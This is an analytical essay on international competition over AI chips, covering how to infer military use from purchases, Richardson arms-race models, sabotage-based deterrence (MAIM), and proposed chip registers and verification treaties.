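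AI chips are harder to interpret than the tubes were. Engineers could measure a tube and compare it with a rocket, but an H100 works equally well for a hospital and a missile designer, so examining the chip doesn't show what the buyer intends to do with it.

Secrecy can be a misleading sign of what a purchase is for. Sanctions prevented Iraq from openly importing military goods, so it had to hide its purchases whether they were for rockets or for centrifuges. Similarly, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips through a chain of intermediaries may only be evading export controls for a civilian project. Concealment is good evidence of a military aim only when a civilian buyer would have no reason to hide the same purchase.

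### Military use without a large purchase

American agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake, underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that the programme was far larger than any intelligence service had thought. The commission found that this shock made analysts determined not to be fooled again, which contributed to their error about the tubes.

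Military use of AI chips is easy to miss because much of it needs no large purchase. Suppose that in a given year, 90% of governments with a military aim and 95% of those without one make no large chip purchase. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. An observer who sees no large purchase should therefore lower a 30% estimate that a government has a military aim only to 29%.

Renting computing power leaves even less evidence than buying chips. When a military unit rents time on a supercomputer, the supplier still owns the chips, and satellite images of the data centre look the same before and after the deal. A unit that downloads a civilian model and runs it on a server it already has may leave no purchase record.

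The best public evidence of small military uses comes from documents that name a buyer and a task, but outsiders see these only if the government publishes them. A democracy with open tenders may therefore look more militarised than a secretive state that does the same work. Before analysts comparing countries draw conclusions from the absence of visible military purchases, they should ask how likely they would have been to see one in each country.

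Better hardware might eventually make it easier to tell how a state uses its chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small security processor to each AI chip, which could prove claims about how the chip's owner had used it. A government that promised to use its chips only for civilian purposes could then provide evidence that it had done so. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop, and that ruling out secret data centres could require intrusive tracking of chips across a whole country.

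Small numbers would remain a problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of perhaps one finished chip in a thousand to look for tampering. The chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

For 1,000 altered chips that is 63%, but for sixteen, the number in the Chinese laboratory's tender, it is only 1.6%. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would probably escape their system, which they designed mainly to govern the most powerful models. Chips that governments have already bought lack the security processor, so inspectors would have to register and monitor them separately.

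## Does one state's buying make others buy more?

A government that sees a rival buying AI chips may buy more itself, and officials often justify their purchases this way. Little evidence shows that rivalry explains much of the buying so far, because better AI models gave every country a reason to want chips at the same time, and companies bought most of them. The fear of falling behind could still be dangerous, since a state that thinks it is losing might try to sabotage the leader.

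### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in 1978. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour can't be sure whether the motive is fear or ambition, so it arms too, which gives the first state more to fear. Both can end up poorer and less safe even if neither wanted a war.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A border fort, for example, is less threatening than a column of tanks. With AI chips, it is very hard to tell attack from defence, because a state can use the same server to look for flaws in its own networks or in a rival's.

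Making a rival less secure can make sense because it can deter an attack, as the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out (cited in Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). It backfires when the rival's response cancels the gain or leaves both states worse off, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly states react to each other.

### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described such reactions with a pair of equations. Let *x* be one state's stock of arms and *y* its rival's. Over a year,

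change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's stock, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own stock holds it back, and *g* is what it would buy for other reasons. For chips, *g* would include demand from science and industry. The rival has a matching equation.

The stocks settle when the right-hand side equals zero. For two identical states with *a* = 1 and *g* = 10, that happens when

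*x* = *kx* + 10, so *x* = 10 ÷ (1 − *k*).

| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | Stock of each state | Part due to rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Near *k* = 1, small changes have large effects. At *k* = 0.95, each state would hold 200, twice as much as at 0.9.

The model leaves out a lot. Its states react mechanically, never negotiate or think ahead, and can always find more to buy. But in a chip shortage, one government's order raises the price for everyone else, so a rival might end up with fewer chips instead of more. The model's states can also respond only by changing their own stock, but the United States responded to China's demand for chips largely by restricting China's supply.

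Richardson's model also assumes that states know exactly what their rivals have, whereas real governments react to what they believe their rivals have. In the late 1950s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), American experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for a rapid buildup. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four. Outsiders' counts of AI chips are also uncertain, especially for military stocks, so a government could easily react to chips that a rival doesn't have.

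### What officials say

Officials have described AI as a contest between states. Choi Sang-mok justified South Korea's GPU purchase by saying that the rivalry had moved from companies to nations, Lim reported. In a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and promised substantial investment in computing. In a speech the same month, he accused America's adversaries of "running a wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

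Some Americans have used China to justify particular programmes. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about China's plans and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people.

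These statements are weak evidence that states buy chips because their rivals do. Officials who want money have good reason to mention a rival, and Transformer describes Schmidt's commission as full of industry insiders. None of the statements includes the number of chips a rival holds. The clearest report of an American reaction is about weapons, not chips. Chinese autonomous drones recently shown at a military parade "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

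Hegseth's memorandum also attributes the race to "commercial AI innovation coming out of America's private sector". It requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon has to keep up with American companies regardless of what China buys.

Official language can change without much effect on purchases. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House had become more cautious about AI by June 2026, but the administration kept requesting money for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure.

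### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is real but doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race, which the political scientist Michael Wallace set out in 1979. It requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%.

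By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and still rejected the term "arms race". He thinks the real competition is over which armed forces can learn to use the technology best.

American military spending has since moved closer to Wallace's threshold. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon's budget rose by more than 13% in 2026, to $1 trillion. After inflation, the increase was closer to 10%. The administration then asked for about $1.5 trillion for 2027, but only about 3% of that is for AI infrastructure. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but short of an arms race.

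Wallace's test could miss an AI race, because a race in one small category barely affects total military spending. If AI were 1% of a military budget and spending on it tripled in a year, that would add only 2% to the whole budget. A better test would measure military spending on AI separately, but Scharre notes that AI is hard to count because it has so many uses.

A stronger objection to calling this an arms race is that much of the money comes from private companies. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes AI production to the pursuit of profit and points out that the leading companies are not building weapons. Scharre makes a similar argument. Including private investment would make the figures much larger, but most of that investment doesn't go to arms.

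Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line and rivals soon copy advances. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Chips are harder to copy than ideas, so a lead in computing power may last longer than a lead in models. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each country sees the other's investment as a sign of aggression.

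In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign so far that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They add that the United States would hardly keep loosening its chip controls if it were set on winning. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chips also fits poorly with a simple race for chips.

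### Better models or a rival's chips?

Two states' chip stocks can rise together without either reacting to the other. In Richardson's model, where *k* is how strongly each state reacts to the other's stock and *g* is its own independent demand, two states with *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 10 each end up with 20. Two states that ignore each other, with *k* = 0 and *g* = 20, also end up with 20 each. An observer who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether the states were reacting to each other or a better AI model had doubled each state's own demand.

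A change that affects only one state would show the difference. Suppose one state's *g* rises by 10 for a domestic reason, such as a new science programme.

| | First state's stock | Second state's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 20 | 20 |
| After, if they react to each other (*k* = 0.5) | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| After, if they don't (*k* = 0) | 30 | 20 |

Researchers could test whether one state's buying makes another buy more by looking for cases where the first state's purchases changed for reasons unrelated to the second. For example, Congress has so far failed to fund the Pentagon's AI request, for reasons unrelated to China. If the Chinese military then bought fewer chips than its own plans implied, that would suggest it had been reacting to American purchases.

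The timing of purchases would also help distinguish between these explanations. If rivalry is the main cause, a state should buy more chips soon after it learns of a rival's purchase, and a secret purchase should have no effect until it leaks. If better models are the cause, purchases should follow major model releases, and neutral countries such as Switzerland should buy at about the same time as the great powers. If companies are behind most of the growth, chip sales should follow their revenue and investment plans, whatever defence ministries do.

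South Korea's announcement shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the month before it, DeepSeek released R1, American companies announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre project, and France announced a large AI campus with Emirati money. Any of these could have influenced Seoul, though none was a military purchase by a rival of South Korea.

The American spy agencies are a clearer case of better models driving demand. They were short of chips because new versions of ChatGPT needed newer hardware. The overall figures support the explanation that companies drive demand. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they would have needed chips to serve their customers even if no government had bought any.

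Scharre's comparison measures how much states spend but not why, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The Sovereign AI Index shows more projects each year but doesn't link them to rivals' purchases. Economists have fitted Richardson's equations to older rivalries, such as the one between India and Pakistan, with mixed results. To do the same for chips, they would need many years of dated purchase records that separate military buyers from civilian ones. Governments haven't been making large purchases for long enough to provide those records, and much of the military data is secret.

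Wars may also prompt states to buy chips. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works in battle. The use of Maven in the Iran war may have impressed foreign governments more than the number of chips the United States has.

### Could a buildup invite sabotage?

A state that falls behind may try to stop its rival instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (who chaired the 2021 commission) and Wang argue that great powers may soon deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

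The argument depends on states believing that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, either because the rival would dominate them or because it would lose control of the system. They must also be able to detect such a project early and disrupt it, at first by cyberattack and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Finally, the state building the superintelligence must expect this response and hold back.

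Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that they are describing a situation that may already be developing, and that they don't advocate attacks. They think careful management could make the threat stable, as happened with nuclear weapons.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could both observe and sabotage the other's projects. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), however, Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need data centres too large to hide, though they admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

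Sabotage might also fail. MIRI's examples of sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons today, so sabotage doesn't always stop a determined state. A defender of MAIM could answer that delaying the leading state is enough if it is only a few months ahead.

A further objection is that nuclear-armed states wouldn't dare to attack each other's data centres. The choice can be written as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would let it dominate, *D* the loss if it did, *r* the chance that an attack would start a major war, and *W* the loss from that war. Attacking makes sense only if

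*p* × *D* > *r* × *W*.

If the two losses are equally bad, *p* must be greater than *r*. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking war over activity that looks harmless while most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think *p* could seem high if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

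Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very secure against hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes could still threaten them. A rival would then have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war.

The argument applies to projects at the frontier, so most government stockpiles wouldn't provoke this kind of attack. South Korea's stockpile is far too small to train a leading model. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal might look more threatening if Congress funded it, since it is meant partly for training. The most likely targets, however, are private data centres like the ones Iran hit in the Gulf. Iran wasn't trying to stop a rival's AI project in that case.

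### Racing and the risk of war

Rendall and colleagues describe other ways in which a race could lead to war. Armed forces might automate more decisions to save time, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two states might disagree about which is stronger, and each might expect to win. A state that thought it was falling behind might attack before the gap grew. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, because the island's disputed status already threatens relations between China and the United States.

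Counting chips would do little to settle such disagreements. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asked how one side could know without fighting that its drone-control software was better than the enemy's. But he also thinks AI might prevent some wars by making surprise attacks harder to hide.

Smaller wars could also draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues break the risk into four parts:

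risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of calming it down).

They judge whether AI would raise or lower these numbers, but not by how much. For illustration, if AI made involvement and escalation each 20% more likely, and cut the chance of calming a crisis from 90% to 80%, the risk would rise by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 2, or about 2.9. Most of the increase would come from failures to calm a crisis, which would double from 10% to 20%. On those numbers, a working hotline between capitals could matter more than the size of either side's chip stock.

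### Declaring or capping stocks

Rivals could reduce mistrust by telling each other what they have. Katzke and Futerman explain why this might work with a simple game. If both states refrain from building superintelligence, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state then expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is better when

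10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9.

Each state needs only 11% confidence in the other, so inspections could be far from perfect. This result assumes that racing is nearly disastrous even for the winner. But ordinary chips are useful in peacetime, and if buying while the rival held back were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would buy regardless of what the other did. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because AI's military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

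The most detailed proposal for declaring chips is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, whoever owned it, and give its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Countries have made similar declarations under earlier arms treaties. They listed their largest warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear forces under the 1991 START I treaty.

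The register would require both sides to reveal things they now keep secret. The United States would have to list the classified sites where its spy agencies run AI. China would have to disclose how many Huawei chips its military has, which its procurement notices don't show. It would also have to list the serial numbers of smuggled Nvidia chips, which could help American investigators trace the smugglers. Each side could also use the register to choose targets for a strike. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in fewer places partly because they would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, but a government that fears sabotage might refuse for the same reason.

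A register doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check, including security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between them, power sensors, and interviews with staff. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could start soon, but much of the hardware still needs development. The methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would miss most small military uses.

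| Measure | What each side would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a national total | Overall computing power | Rivals can't check it |
| Register of clusters | Sites, chip types, numbers and serial numbers | Hidden chips, and a list of targets |
| Checks on use | Data traffic, power use and staff accounts | Unfinished technology |
| Limits on training | Code and data for larger training runs | Better methods need less computing |
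| Cap on stocks | Everything in the register, plus new production | Agreeing on each side's share |

Scher and colleagues would limit training and let countries keep their chips. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a small fraction of what today's largest models use. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, which is why the draft leaves smaller clusters unmonitored. The treaty would also restrict research, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

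A cap on stocks would be harder to negotiate. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so an equal cap would either force American companies to shut down chips or leave China free to keep building. A cap that preserved the present ratio would lock in China's disadvantage. Negotiators of the Washington Naval Treaty faced the same problem and allowed Japan three tons of its largest warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty in 1936.
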